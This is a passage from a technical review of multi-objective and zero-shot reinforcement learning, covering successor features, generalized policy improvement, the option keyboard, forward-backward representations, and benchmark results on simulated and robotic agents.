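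- If every training run returns an optimal policy, the method finds a convex coverage set after finitely many runs.
- If every run returns a policy within ε of optimal, the finished set loses at most ε under any weighting.
- If training stops early, the loss is limited by the distance to the nearest trained weights, as in the second theorem of Barreto and colleagues.

The first guarantee is weaker than it looks because "finitely many" follows from the number of policies being finite, and an 84-cell maze with four actions has 4⁸⁴ policies, or about 10⁵⁰. The second is more useful because training runs are never perfect. The method can also keep a half-trained policy and return to the same weights later, which optimistic linear support wasn't designed to do.

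The same paper uses GPI to choose which remembered steps to replay while training a policy. The priority of a step is the size of a TD error in which the next value is the best over all actions and all stored policies:

| φ·w + γ max over a′ and i of ψᵢ(s′, a′)·w − ψ(s, a)·w |

A large replay priority means that some other stored policy has a better continuation than the policy in training. With only one stored policy, this reduces to the usual rule of replaying the most surprising steps first. Alegre and colleagues justify it with a theorem that a policy is optimal for its weights exactly when GPI over the stored set can't improve it anywhere.

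### How the set grows with the number of objectives

Suppose a robot passes through a corridor of five rooms, and in each room it must take one of two kinds of item found nowhere else. If each kind of item is a separate objective, there are ten objectives and 2⁵ = 32 ways through the corridor, each of which is best under some weighting. With twenty objectives there are 1,024 ways through, and with forty there are more than a million.

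The number of corners can also grow quickly with the number of objectives, d. *Efficiently Constructing Convex Approximation Sets in Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) gives a bound for a related algorithm that is proportional to the number of candidate weightings raised to the power d/2, rounded down. With a hundred candidates, this power is a hundred for two or three objectives and ten billion for ten. Real problems may stay far below the bound, but Roijers's thesis claims an advantage for optimistic linear support over the main alternative only with "moderate numbers of objectives".

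This growth is a problem when each state has its own feature. A convex coverage set would then contain an optimal policy for every reward that depends only on the state, and the 2022 paper by Alegre and colleagues shows that optimistic linear support would find such a set in principle. But the 84-cell maze would have 84 objectives, and they concede that the method may be impractical with that many.

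GPI often needs fewer policies than the coverage set contains. In the five-room corridor it needs only one. The robot's choice in one room doesn't affect what it can take later, so the later rooms add the same amount to both scores, and GPI picks the item with the higher weight. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva found a smaller reduction in Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. The coverage set has ten policies, one per treasure. GPI was optimal for every weighting after three training runs, while the stored policies alone covered every weighting only after thirteen.

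Alver and Precup proved that n policies are enough for n features under strict conditions. The environment must have no randomness, the agent must be able to collect each feature without touching the others, and performance must be measured by total undiscounted reward. Each policy is trained to collect one feature and avoid the rest. The three-room building breaks these conditions because items come in batches of different sizes and the robot collects some on its first step. The two single-item policies gave 16 there instead of 20.

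An agent can also settle for approximate coverage. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) measures how closely mixtures of a few basis policies reproduce the state visits of the best policy for each weighting, and finds that a small set covers the Pareto front much better than a single policy. (Other methods avoid a stored list altogether by learning one representation that yields a policy for each new reward.)

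### Weights that change from state to state

Plain GPI applies the operator's weights in every state. *The Option Keyboard* lets the agent choose the weights. A robot that has learned to walk and to grasp can set both weights to 1 to do both, or set the grasping weight to −1 to walk while keeping its hands empty. The paper compares the stored policies to piano keys and the weightings to chords. A second policy, the *meta-policy*, learns which weights to use in each situation, and GPI uses those weights to select an action.

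In the three-room building this reduces the number of stored policies from three to one. Suppose the robot has stored only the balanced policy, the one that goes to room C, and would take the letters if it ever found itself in room B. It knows ψ for each door out of A: (8, 8) for the left, (0, 14) for the right and (8, 12) for the middle. The meta-policy can steer it to every policy in the coverage set:

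| Operator wants | Weights used in A | Scores for left, right, middle | Next room | Total collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels only | (1, −1) | 0, −14, −4 | B, with weights (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Letters only | (0, 1) | 8, 14, 12 | B, with weights (0, 1) | (0, 14) |
| Both equally | (1, 1) | 16, 14, 20 | C, with weights (1, 1) | (8, 12) |

In the first row, the operator is indifferent to letters, with weights (1, 0). Under these weights, the left and middle doors in room A would tie at 8, and the robot might go through the middle one and end up with nine parcels. The meta-policy gives letters a weight of −1 in room A only because this makes GPI choose the left door. The weights used there therefore don't reflect the robot's objective.

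*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* gives a method for finding a small set of stored policies that is enough for every weighting. The method starts with one policy for equal weights and trains the meta-policy on corner weights. At each corner, it checks whether any action would bring a higher return than the one the trained meta-policy picks. If so, no choice of weights makes GPI take that action, and the method trains a new stored policy for one of the corners with a better action. It stops when no corner has a better action. In the building, it would stop with one policy.

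The paper proves that the resulting set is never larger than the smallest convex coverage set and allows optimal behaviour for every linear weighting. The proof assumes that each training run finds an optimal policy and that the meta-policy learns a perfect choice of weights whenever one exists. The implementation tests for better actions only on a random sample of past experience and stops refining the meta-policy after five rounds, so the theorem does not guarantee that a trained agent has found such a set.

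The option keyboard also relies less on its stored policies, but it requires training a meta-policy. This can still be worthwhile because the same chord often works for many steps in a row, which makes choosing a chord easier than choosing every action. A meta-policy can also compensate for mistakes in ψ. Alegre (2023) warns in *Towards Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that one wrong value estimate may ruin a GPI policy. If the robot overestimates the value of the left door, plain GPI keeps choosing it, but a meta-policy trained on actual rewards can learn weights that lead GPI to choose another door.

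### Compromises that no weighting selects

Storing a compromise policy doesn't help if it isn't best under any weighting. Suppose a robot has three routes, which bring back 10 parcels, 4 parcels and 4 letters, or 10 letters. All three are on the Pareto front, because no route beats another on one item without losing on the other. But when the weights add up to 1, the mixed route always scores 4w₁ + 4w₂ = 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. If an operator gradually shifts weight from parcels to letters, the robot brings back 10 parcels until the weights are equal, then switches to 10 letters.

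The Pareto front is *concave* here, meaning the middle point lies below the straight line between its neighbours. The mixed route would have to yield at least ten items in total to be best for some weights.

Whether this is a problem depends on what the operator cares about. If only long-run averages matter, the robot can toss a coin before each trip to choose between the two extreme routes. It then averages (5, 5), which beats the mixed route's (4, 4) on both objectives, so it loses nothing by ignoring the mixed route. This is why Roijers recommends the convex coverage set when policies may be random, even if preferences aren't linear.

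Suppose instead that every trip has to bring back some of each item, and that a trip is worth the smaller of its two counts. The mixed route is worth 4 every time. The coin-tossing robot always brings back none of one item, so each of its trips is worth 0, although the smaller count in its average load is 5. Mertens and colleagues describe this as the difference between the utility of the average outcome and the average utility of single outcomes. A company that processes thousands of videos a day can reasonably care about the average outcome, but a patient goes through a treatment once, so the single outcome matters more.

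A standard agent with successor features can't optimize the smaller-number rule by reweighting, because it can only take weighted sums of its totals. If the non-linear part applies to single steps, as with the harm from one hard collision, the designer can add it as another feature before training. A rule about the whole trip is harder, since the state must also record what the robot has collected so far. Mertens and colleagues argue that some problems need several kinds of rule at once, such as a work schedule that must limit a worker's exposure to toxic substances per day, per month and over the long run. They know of no method that optimizes all three together.

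The option keyboard helps in some of these cases. With weights of (−1, −1), the mixed route scores −8 and the other two score −10, so a meta-policy can select the mixed route. This stops working if there is a fourth route that brings back nothing and so always scores 0. The mixed route's totals, (4, 4), are then an average of the other three routes' totals in proportions 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Its score is the same average of their scores, so it can't be higher than all of them whatever weights the meta-policy picks. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* proves with its own four-action example that some tasks remain out of reach even if the agent has stored a full convex coverage set.

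## Learning to handle rewards that were not named in advance

An agent with successor features can respond only to priorities that its chosen features can express. Suppose the delivery robot predicts parcels, letters and energy use, and residents then ask it to stay away from the hospital at night. No weighting of those three features expresses that request. Even a request that fits the features may need a policy unlike any on the robot's list, and GPI can then miss the best behaviour, as it missed room C.

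Researchers have worked on both limits under the name *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, which means producing a good policy for a newly stated reward without further training or planning. Universal successor features replace the list of policies with one network that covers a continuous range of them, but somebody still has to supply the features. Forward-backward representations learn the features as well.

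### One network for many policies

Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, gave the network that predicts ψ an extra input, the *task vector* z, which has one number per reward feature. The vector names a policy, π_z, which is the best one when the reward weights equal z. The network predicts that policy's successor features, ψ(s, a, z), and the policy acts greedily on them:

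π_z(s) = the action a that maximizes ψ(s, a, z)·z

This is circular because the predictions describe a policy that is derived from them. Q-learning is circular in the same way, and both methods handle it by correcting estimates against other estimates until they agree.

Multiplying the successor features by w gives the policy's value under the operator's weights. When those weights change, the agent can set z = w to get predictions for a policy made for the new weights.

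To train the network, the agent draws several task vectors z at random and computes the usual list of TD errors for each, using the action π_z would take in the next state. The operator's weights w don't appear in these errors, so the network learns about many policies from one step of experience, including some the agent has never followed.

In the three-room building, the robot might receive orders only for parcels or only for letters, but also draw z = (1, 1) during training. If it has tried every action in room C, it can learn the balanced policy, which takes the middle door, without receiving an order for both items.

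Borsa and colleagues used a similar example, in which a traveller can go straight to the best coffee or the best food but must do a little research to find places that serve both. The coffee-only and food-only policies never do the research, so GPI over those two policies doesn't either. Their network, trained on the same two tasks, came close to the best choice for every mixture of the two.

The network's predictions for an unfamiliar task vector may be poor, so Borsa and colleagues let the agent apply GPI to any set of task vectors. Predictions are more reliable for the training vectors, but these may lie far from the new weights w, which z = w matches exactly. Using both isn't always best, because a single overestimate at z = w can mislead GPI. In their tests, the combination sometimes did worse than the training vectors alone, especially when some weights were negative, which the agent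 had never met in training.

### Where the features come from

Universal successor features still need the features φ to be supplied. In *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (2019), the agent builds its own features by looking for behaviours that differ from one another.

Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*, looked for quantities that the agent can change independently, such as an object's horizontal position, vertical position and colour. They divided each quantity into bins, made each bin a feature, and trained one policy to reach each bin. With k quantities and m bins, GPI over these km policies can achieve at least (m + 1)ᵏ goals, where the extra 1 counts the option of ignoring a quantity. For example, three quantities with five bins each need 15 policies and cover at least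 216 goals. The guarantee holds only if the agent can control each quantity without disturbing the others, and only for goals where order doesn't matter, such as putting toys in a box.

Learning φ first and ψ afterwards requires a separate training objective for each, and features learned with the first may not suit the second. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) call this problem the "curse of φ" in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. According to *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022), successor features can fail even when φ describes the state sensibly, for example by its coordinates (x, y). A weighted sum of x and y increases in a single direction, so as a reward, it can encourage going north-east but not going to the square in the middle of town.

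### Predicting visits and compressing them

Forward-backward (FB) representations avoid a separate feature-learning stage by returning to Dayan's idea of counting visits to states. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced the version that covers many policies at once.

A table of visits fails in a continuous space, because a robot almost never returns to exactly the same point. The *successor measure* counts time spent in regions instead. For a region X of states and actions,

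M^π(s, a, X) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr( (sₜ, aₜ) is in X ), starting from a in s and following π

The agent learns a density, m, which compares this time with how often its training data visit the same region. If 2 percent of the recorded steps are in the market square and the policy's expected discounted time there is 0.4, the average density in the square is 0.4/0.02 = 20. Writing x for a step drawn at random from the data, the value of the policy under any reward r is

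Q(s, a) = E[ m(s, a, x) r(x) ]

The agent can therefore evaluate a policy by averaging recorded rewards, each multiplied by its density.

FB approximates the density by a product of two lists of d numbers:

m(s, a, x) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(x), when the agent follows π_z

F, the forward part, summarizes where the agent goes after taking action a in state s. B, the backward part, summarizes how agents get to x. A large product of the two means that π_z often leads from (s, a) to x. For a single policy in the 84-cell maze, a full table has 112,896 entries, while F and B with d = 20 have 13,440 in total.

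Touati and Ollivier define π_z as the policy that picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. If the factorization is exact, this definition gives an optimal policy for every reward, by the following argument:

1. Put the factorization into the formula for Q. The value of π_z under reward r is F(s, a, z)·E[r(x)B(x)].
2. Call the average E[r(x)B(x)] z_r. It is a list of d numbers that depends on the reward but not on the policy.
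3. Follow the policy whose task vector is z_r. Its value is F(s, a, z_r)·z_r.
4. By definition, this policy picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z_r)·z_r, so it always takes the best action according to its own Q-values. Greedy improvement can't change such a policy, so it is optimal.

Touati and Ollivier also give a small example in which two numbers are enough to reach any destination on a ring. Suppose a robot on a ring road with twelve stops, laid out like a clock face, can drive one stop forward, drive one stop back, or stay. Let B(x) be the coordinates of stop x on a clock face of radius 1, and let F be the coordinates of the stop where an action leads. To get from stop 2 to stop 5, the robot sets z = B(5) and scores each action by the dot product of F and z. This is the cosine of the angle between the stop where the action leads and the destination. Driving forward to 3 scores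 cos 60° = 0.5, staying scores 0, and going back to 1 scores −0.5, so the robot drives forward. These products aren't visit densities, since some are negative, but choosing the highest score gives a best action for every start and destination.

### The training loss

The agent trains F and B on recorded steps without any rewards from the environment. For each step from (s, a) to s′, it draws a task vector z and an unrelated recorded step x, and reduces

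E[ ( F(s, a, z)·B(x) − γF̄(s′, a′, z)·B̄(x) )² ] − 2E[ F(s, a, z)·B(s, a) ] + λ‖E[BBᵀ] − I‖²

where a′ is the action of π_z in s′. The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which the update treats as fixed, as in deep Q-learning.

The squared term pushes the prediction at the current state toward γ times the prediction at the next state, which is Dayan's recursion without the present visit. Predicting zero everywhere would satisfy this term alone.

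The second term prevents that. The robot is at (s, a) now, so the density there must include the present visit, and the term lowers the loss when the network predicts a higher density at that point. It comes from expanding the squared error of the full recursion, in which the present visit appears as a spike at (s, a), and dropping the parts that F and B can't change.

In a world with one state and one action, the product F·B is a single number, m, and the two terms give the right answer. If γ = 0.9 and the old copy predicts 5, the agent minimizes (m − 4.5)² − 2m, which is lowest at m = 5.5. Repeating this with an updated copy gives 5.95, then 6.355, and so on, approaching the correct answer of 10.

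The penalty with λ fixes the scale of F and B. Doubling F and halving B leaves every product the same, so the other terms don't change. The penalty pushes the components of B toward an average square of 1 and toward being uncorrelated with each other.

Many later versions add a fourth term, a loss that trains the product F·z directly as an ordinary Q-function, using a reward built from B and z. F·z is trained directly because only this product affects the choice of action (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026, *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*).

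They also found a weakness in drawing z at random. In a space with many dimensions, most directions have little to do with anything the agent can change, so all policies earn nearly the same return, which makes it hard to distinguish good policies from bad ones during training. For random z of length 1, the average variance in return between policies is the total variance of their feature totals divided by d. If policies differ along five directions with variance 1 each, this average is 0.1 for d = 50 and 0.01 for d = 500. Bendib and colleagues instead compute z from stretches of recorded behaviour, which improved average performance by about 20 percent.

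### From a new reward to a policy

When a reward arrives, the agent computes

z = E[ r(s, a)B(s, a) ]

by averaging over recorded steps, and then acts by π_z. The steps should come from the same distribution as the training data, or the agent has to correct for the difference. If the task is to reach one place, no averaging is needed, because z is simply B at that place. To reach a customer and avoid the hospital, the operator can set z = B(customer) − λB(hospital), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The agent never had to train on the hospital as a feature.

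The encoding is linear, so adding two rewards adds their vectors, but the best Q-values for the sum are generally not the sum of the separate Q-values. A robot that can collect either of two equal rewards should go to the nearer one. F handles this because it takes the new z as an input and makes predictions for a different policy.

Touati and Ollivier prove that if the factorization's average error over the data is at most ε from every starting point, the policy loses at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward compared with the optimal policy. With γ = 0.9, the densities average 10, so an error of 0.1 is one percent of the average. For rewards between −1 and 1, the bound still allows a loss of 3, when the largest possible return is 10.

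### F as successor features

FB contains successor features whose φ comes from B. Write C for the average E[BBᵀ] and define the features φ(x) = C⁻¹B(x). Their successor features under π_z are their expected discounted totals, which the density gives as an average over the data:

ψ(s, a, z) = E[ φ(x) m(s, a, x) ]

= E[ C⁻¹B(x) B(x)ᵀF(s, a, z) ]

= C⁻¹C F(s, a, z)

= F(s, a, z)

*Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and Bendib and colleagues both state this identity. When the penalty is fully satisfied, C is the identity matrix and φ equals B.

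Fitting the reward by least squares as a weighted sum of these features gives the weights E[rB], which is the task vector z. FB is therefore a universal successor-feature method that learns φ and ψ with one loss.

### What the compression loses

An exact factorization is guaranteed to exist for every policy when d is at least the number of state-action pairs, which is 336 for the 84-cell maze. With fewer dimensions, the agent replaces a reward with its *projection*, the closest reward that a weighted sum of the features can express, and treats the part uncorrelated with the features as zero.

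On the ring road, with only the two clock-face coordinates as features, a reward of 1 at stop 12 becomes a smooth curve that peaks at 1/6 at stop 12, falls to zero at stops 3 and 9, and reaches −1/6 at stop 6. The peak is in the right place, so the robot still gets there. But if there is a reward of 1 at both stop 12 and stop 4, the two curves add up to one that peaks at stop 2. The robot stays there and collects neither reward. If the rewards are at stops 12 and 6, the curves cancel, z is zero, and every action gets the same score.

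Real agents show milder forms of this blurring. In a four-room maze, Touati and Ollivier's agent often stopped next to its goal when d was 25, and the values were much sharper with d = 75. A small d preserves the strongest patterns in the visit counts, which tend to be long-range, so the agent learns which part of the maze to go to before it learns the exact cell.

Raising d helps, and the computation grows only in proportion to d. A designer who knows that rewards will depend on one part of the state, such as a robot's position, can also train B on that part alone. FB then aims to cover every reward that is a function of position, including non-linear ones, while ordinary successor features with position as φ cover only weighted sums of the position coordinates.

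FB learns nothing about places its data never reach, however many dimensions it has, and Touati and Ollivier assume that some other method has explored the environment well. Actions missing from the data cause a further problem, which Jeen studied in agents that learn only from fixed recordings (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The training target uses the action that looks best in the next state. If the data don't include that action there, no recorded step can correct an estimate that is too high, and the error spreads to earlier states. Jeen found that FB's predicted values rose as the datasets became smaller and poorer, even though the resulting policies did badly. Trained on a maze dataset with every "left" move removed, FB failed to reach either of two goals, while a version that lowers the values of unrecorded actions reached both.

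### Which features are best

Until recently, researchers chose features by trial and error or informal argument. In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) derived the features that give the best average performance on rewards not specified in advance, without assuming that those rewards are linear combinations of the features.

Ollivier considered three kinds of random reward: noise at every state and action, a single random goal, and a random number of scattered rewards with random sizes and signs. The agent starts from a reference policy, such as the one that collected the data, and is penalized for departing from it. The same features are best for all three. They are the reward patterns that, for their size, create the largest differences in value between actions in the same state. A reward that is the same everywhere creates no such differences, so a feature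 for it would be useless.

When the environment has no randomness and γ is close to 1, the features to use are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of a matrix formed by adding the reference policy's successor representation to its counterpart for time running backwards. These eigenvectors are the patterns that the combined matrix amplifies most. They vary slowly across the environment, so they indicate roughly where the agent is. When γ is close to 0, fine detail matters most, because the agent only compares the immediate rewards of its next actions.

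These features differ from B and from *Laplacian eigenfunctions*, an older choice that comes from one-step transitions instead of long-run visits. Both come closer to the optimum than the other features that researchers had compared, and Ollivier suggests that this may explain why they had performed best in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*

Ollivier also proved that features can't be judged by how far the estimated Q-values are from satisfying their own Bellman equation. For random noise or random goals, the average squared error is always the number of state-action pairs minus the number of independent features. In the 84-cell maze, any 50 independent features, good or bad, give 336 − 50 = 286.

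The proofs are approximations that hold when a strong penalty keeps the agent close to the reference policy. It isn't clear how far they apply to agents that depart from it freely. Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning the optimal features, and even those replace each reward with its projection.

### Alternatives to learning every policy

FB has to learn a prediction and a policy for every z, and each depends on the other. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) introduces one-step FB, which is simpler to train because it predicts visits only for the policy that collected the data. Given a reward, the agent makes one greedy improvement to that policy, so the result may not be optimal. For example, if the data came from a mouse moving at random, one improvement would still leave it outside the corridor between the walls of lava.

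*Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that learns which outcomes are possible instead of keeping a list of policies. One network models the range of feature totals that, according to the data, can follow from a state, and a second gives an action for reaching any chosen total. In room A of the three-room building, the first network would produce the seven totals from (10, 0) to (0, 14). With equal weights, the agent would pick (8, 12), which scores 20, and the second network would send it through the middle door.

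The method can join pieces of different recorded trips. If one trip went through the left door and took parcels, and another went through the right door and took letters, the network can learn that (8, 8) is possible. The method can't find outcomes whose pieces are missing from the data, and the agent ignores totals to which the network assigns too low a probability. Zhu and colleagues restrict the method to environments without randomness, because otherwise a total that came from luck would look like one the agent could choose to reach.

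When the objectives are known and only their weights are uncertain, reward-free learning can serve as extra training. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, first tried plain FB on such problems and found it did worse than existing multi-objective methods, probably because it explores without regard to which states matter for the objectives.

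Chen and colleagues then use the known objectives to choose z. For a reward φ·w, the encoding is z = Hw, where H = E[Bφᵀ] has one column per objective. With two objectives, all these vectors lie in a plane, however large d is, and training on that plane alone gives the agent too little variety. They therefore compute z from small random batches of remembered steps. The differences between batches scatter the vectors around the useful ones, so the agent also practises on related rewards. They also train F·z on the actual rewards, which plain FB does not use in training.

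### How the families relate

Di Ventura and colleagues classify zero-shot methods by what the agent learns and by whether the training targets depend on a reward. *Direct* methods learn Q-values with a description of the reward as an input. *Compositional* methods learn another quantity, such as ψ, and combine it with the reward later.

| Method | What the agent learns | Do training targets depend on a reward? | Work for a new reward |
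|---|---|---|---|
| Direct methods | Q-values for each described reward | Yes | Encode the reward |
| Successor features with GPI | ψ for each stored policy | No | Fit w, then compare all stored policies |
| Universal successor features | ψ for a continuous range of policies | Yes, through random z | Fit z |
| Forward-backward | F and B | Yes, through random z | Average r times B |
| One-step forward-backward | Visits of the data-collecting policy | No | Average r times B |

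Forward-backward (FB) representations count as reward-dependent even though they are trained without real rewards, because each random z stands for a made-up reward. This is also why a single z is enough to specify a policy, whereas generalized policy improvement (GPI) has to search a list of policies, which takes longer with each policy added.

The families also make different errors, which Di Ventura and colleagues computed exactly in a four-room maze with 104 cells. Successor-feature methods lost value because the features couldn't express every reward, and this loss disappeared as features were added. FB had no separate loss of this kind, but compressing the visit counts into d numbers had a similar effect. Universal successor features and FB had larger prediction errors than GPI because one model had to cover many policies, and those errors grew with d. GPI kept a separate ψ for each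 policy and predicted well, but its fixed list of policies covered a smaller share of the weights as their range grew. The total errors were of similar size. When the rewards in use differ from those in training, universal successor features and FB therefore predict less accurately, while GPI lacks the policy it needs.

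## Simulation and robot experiments: how well reweighted agents perform

Researchers can compare a reweighted agent with one that starts learning the new objective from scratch. If the reweighted agent performs better, its stored predictions are useful. Comparing it with an agent trained fully on that objective alone shows how much performance the operator loses by not retraining. Many experiments include only agents that start from scratch or other reweighting methods, so they show progress but not how far the reweighted agent falls short of a fully trained one.

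### Collecting objects and reaching targets

Barreto and colleagues first tested SFQL, their algorithm that stores one ψ per task, in a simulated four-room building. The agent started in one room and had to reach a goal in the farthest one. On the way it could pick up objects of three classes by passing over them. Each class had a reward between −1 and 1. The experimenters drew new rewards at random every 20,000 steps, so an object worth collecting in one task could be worth avoiding in the next. Each of the 30 runs lasted 250 tasks, or five million steps.

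SFQL's average return was more than twice that of probabilistic policy reuse, an older method that also draws on every policy learned so far. Policy reuse earned roughly twice the return of Q-learning. One version of SFQL was given four features that predicted the reward exactly. Other versions learned their features from data that Q-learning had collected in the first 20 tasks, and earned no reward during those tasks. These versions also beat both baselines and reached good performance sooner than the version with exact features. Barreto and colleagues suggest this was because the learned features were active almost everywhere in the building, so the agent had something to learn from at nearly every step.

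Because the walls never moved and the reward was always a weighted sum of the same few quantities, the test measures how much successor features and GPI help when their assumptions hold. The comparison doesn't include the best possible return for each task, so it doesn't show how close SFQL came to it.

The second experiment did include a single-task comparison. A simulated arm with two joints had to move its tip to one of 12 targets, and the agent trained on only four of them. Barreto and colleagues scaled the results so that 0 matched an untrained agent's performance and 1 matched that of a DQN trained separately on each target. Whenever their agent trained on a target, its return there quickly became near-optimal. Its returns on the other targets rose at the same time, including the eight it never trained on.

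The agent practised on four targets and was tested on the other eight, but its features were the negative distances to all 12. So during training it was already learning to predict its distance to the test targets. A thirteenth target added later would have no feature of its own, and the arm could reach it only if some weighted sum of the 12 distances happened to peak at its location.

The same group then used larger networks. In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), an agent in a first-person 3D environment performed well on unseen tasks almost immediately. *Fast Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Policy Updates* (2020) showed that when the stored policies suit the new task, fitting w takes much less experience than ordinary reinforcement learning.

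### Benchmarks with competing objectives

The early agents trained on tasks the experimenters chose. In 2022 Alegre and colleagues tested whether an agent does better when it chooses its own training weights by optimistic linear support. They used a similar arm with four targets. Their agent solved the problem after five training runs, while agents that chose weights at random, or always trained on the worst case, had not solved it after 15. Up to the fifth run, GPI did much better than the best single stored policy, so an agent with only a few policies gains the most from combining them.

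In the four-room building, always training on the worst case was ahead for the first five runs and then stopped improving. Alver and Precup's recipe, which trains one policy per feature, did poorly. Alegre and colleagues think this is because the recipe's guarantee covers only undiscounted totals, and the test used discounted ones.

They also simulated an operator who keeps changing priorities. After 15 training runs on the arm, they drew new weights every 10,000 steps, and the agent had to respond without further training. The policies found by optimistic linear support matched or beat those of every other method after each change. A DQN agent, which had to revise its Q-values every time, struggled to keep up. The other agents had already trained for a long time, so the test measures how quickly a trained agent responds, not whether the extra training was worthwhile.

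In their 2023 paper on prioritization, Alegre and colleagues limited training runs to 4,000 steps in Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine test. Because the runs stopped too soon, optimistic linear support stored policies that were not yet optimal and ended with a worse set of policies. The newer method, which trains on weights where GPI predicts an improvement, reached a loss near zero even under the least favourable weights.

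It did the same in Minecart, where a cart digs up two kinds of ore and tries to save fuel. In both problems, a reweighted agent was therefore about as good as an agent trained for that task alone, but the first problem has only two objectives and Minecart has only three.

A harder test used a simulated one-legged robot that had to trade forward speed against jumping height. The GPI-based method scored higher on average across 100 weightings than a rival method that trained six agents on different weightings and had ten times as much experience. Nobody knows the best possible set of policies for this robot, so we can't tell from this experiment how close the GPI-based method came to it.

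### One trained agent and many new rewards

Zero-shot methods face a harder test because they train before anyone specifies an objective. In ExORL, a standard benchmark, one agent first collects data by seeking out unfamiliar situations. The zero-shot agent trains on this data without rewards. Researchers then give it a reward, such as one for walking or jumping, and measure its performance. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, FB trained on good data reached 85 percent of the performance of agents trained with the task's reward.

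More recent papers often compare zero-shot methods only with each other. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) tested FB and several alternatives on 16 ExORL tasks. Its method, ZOL, keeps a trained FB model and searches for a better task vector z once the reward is known. It estimates each candidate's return from the recorded steps, giving more weight to steps that the candidate policy would visit often. LoLA and ReLA also adjust z, but they need new interaction with the environment. TD-JEPA learns its features by predicting its own future internal representations.

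The table gives the average return over the four tasks in each domain. A perfect score is 1,000.

| Domain | FB | ZOL | LoLA | ReLA | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (two legs) | 809 | 822 | 793 | 671 | 768 |
| Cheetah | 459 | 513 | 513 | 448 | 536 |
| Quadruped | 441 | 480 | 481 | 567 | 553 |
| Point moving in a maze | 662 | 695 | 681 | 658 | 357 |
| All 16 tasks | 593 | 627 | 617 | 586 | 553 |

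ZOL has the highest overall average, about 6 percent above FB, and beat FB in every task. But no method is best everywhere. TD-JEPA leads on the cheetah and comes last in the maze by a wide margin. Asadulaev and colleagues write that ZOL does particularly well on high-dimensional bodies like the quadruped, but at least one other method beat it on each of the four quadruped tasks. The error ranges come from 100 repeated trials, so they don't measure how much the scores would change if the model were retrained.

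Scores also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. FB scored 982 when the walker had to spin and 125 when the cheetah had to run. Without an agent trained on the cheetah's task for comparison, a reader can't tell how much of that low score comes from the difficulty of running and how much from the lack of task-specific training.

OGBench, another benchmark, rewards an agent only for reaching a goal. On average, FB succeeded 45 percent of the time and ZOL 47 percent, a difference much smaller than the spread in most individual results. FB guided a four-legged "ant" through a medium-sized maze 95 percent of the time when its recordings showed ants navigating that maze. In a larger maze, where the agent had to join separate pieces of recorded trips, FB succeeded 36 percent of the time. When a robot arm had to handle two cubes, FB never succeeded and ZOL succeeded 1 percent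 of the time.

### Choosing the wrong policy from a good model

Some of the lost performance comes from how an agent chooses z. FB computes z by averaging over the recorded steps, so the regions that fill most of the recording influence it most. Asadulaev and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that moves around a ring-shaped area, with most of its data coming from near the inner edge. When they gave it rewards shaped like a square, a cross and two circles, FB's z reproduced only smooth, blurred versions. ZOL recovered the shapes using the same trained model, which shows that the model could already represent these rewards but the averaging formula didn't find the right z.

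Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, ran a much larger search for policies. They looked for many different ways of doing a task well, so that a robot with a damaged leg, for instance, could switch to a gait that avoids using it. They varied z in a frozen behavioral foundation model (a common name for a trained zero-shot agent) and kept the best policy for each kind of behaviour. On 18 tasks, this matched or beat methods that varied the weights of a policy network directly. Those methods scored close to zero on tasks with rare rewards.

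The quality of the collection levelled off early in the model's training, well before its zero-shot performance did. A partly trained model can therefore contain good policies that the usual formula doesn't yet select. But finding them took 200,000 trial episodes per run, or between 100 and 200 million steps, which is too slow for an operator who wants a robot to change its priorities at once.

### Humanoids and a robot dog

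The ExORL agents learn from recordings that another agent made. Robots with many joints need a better source of data, because random movements rarely produce standing or walking. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni et al., 2025) trained FB on a simulated humanoid while steering its behaviour towards recordings of human movement. At each step the agent receives 358 numbers describing the body and outputs 69 to control it. One trained model could imitate movements, reach poses and optimize new rewards, and it was competitive with methods trained for each task. Asadulaev and colleagues later improved the same model's results by searching for better values of z, which shows that its original choices of z weren't the best available.

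A related model, BFM-Zero, ran on a physical humanoid in 2025 and also relied on human movement data. Similarly large collections of movement data don't exist for four-legged robots. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* describes an attempt to train FB without any recordings on a Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog with 12 joints. The robot learned in simulation from its own experience.

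Plain FB explored with random task vectors. The variety of its movements stopped growing, its performance fell, and it dragged its feet. An extra training signal for natural movement stopped the dragging but reduced performance further. The researchers suspect that this signal favoured standing still.

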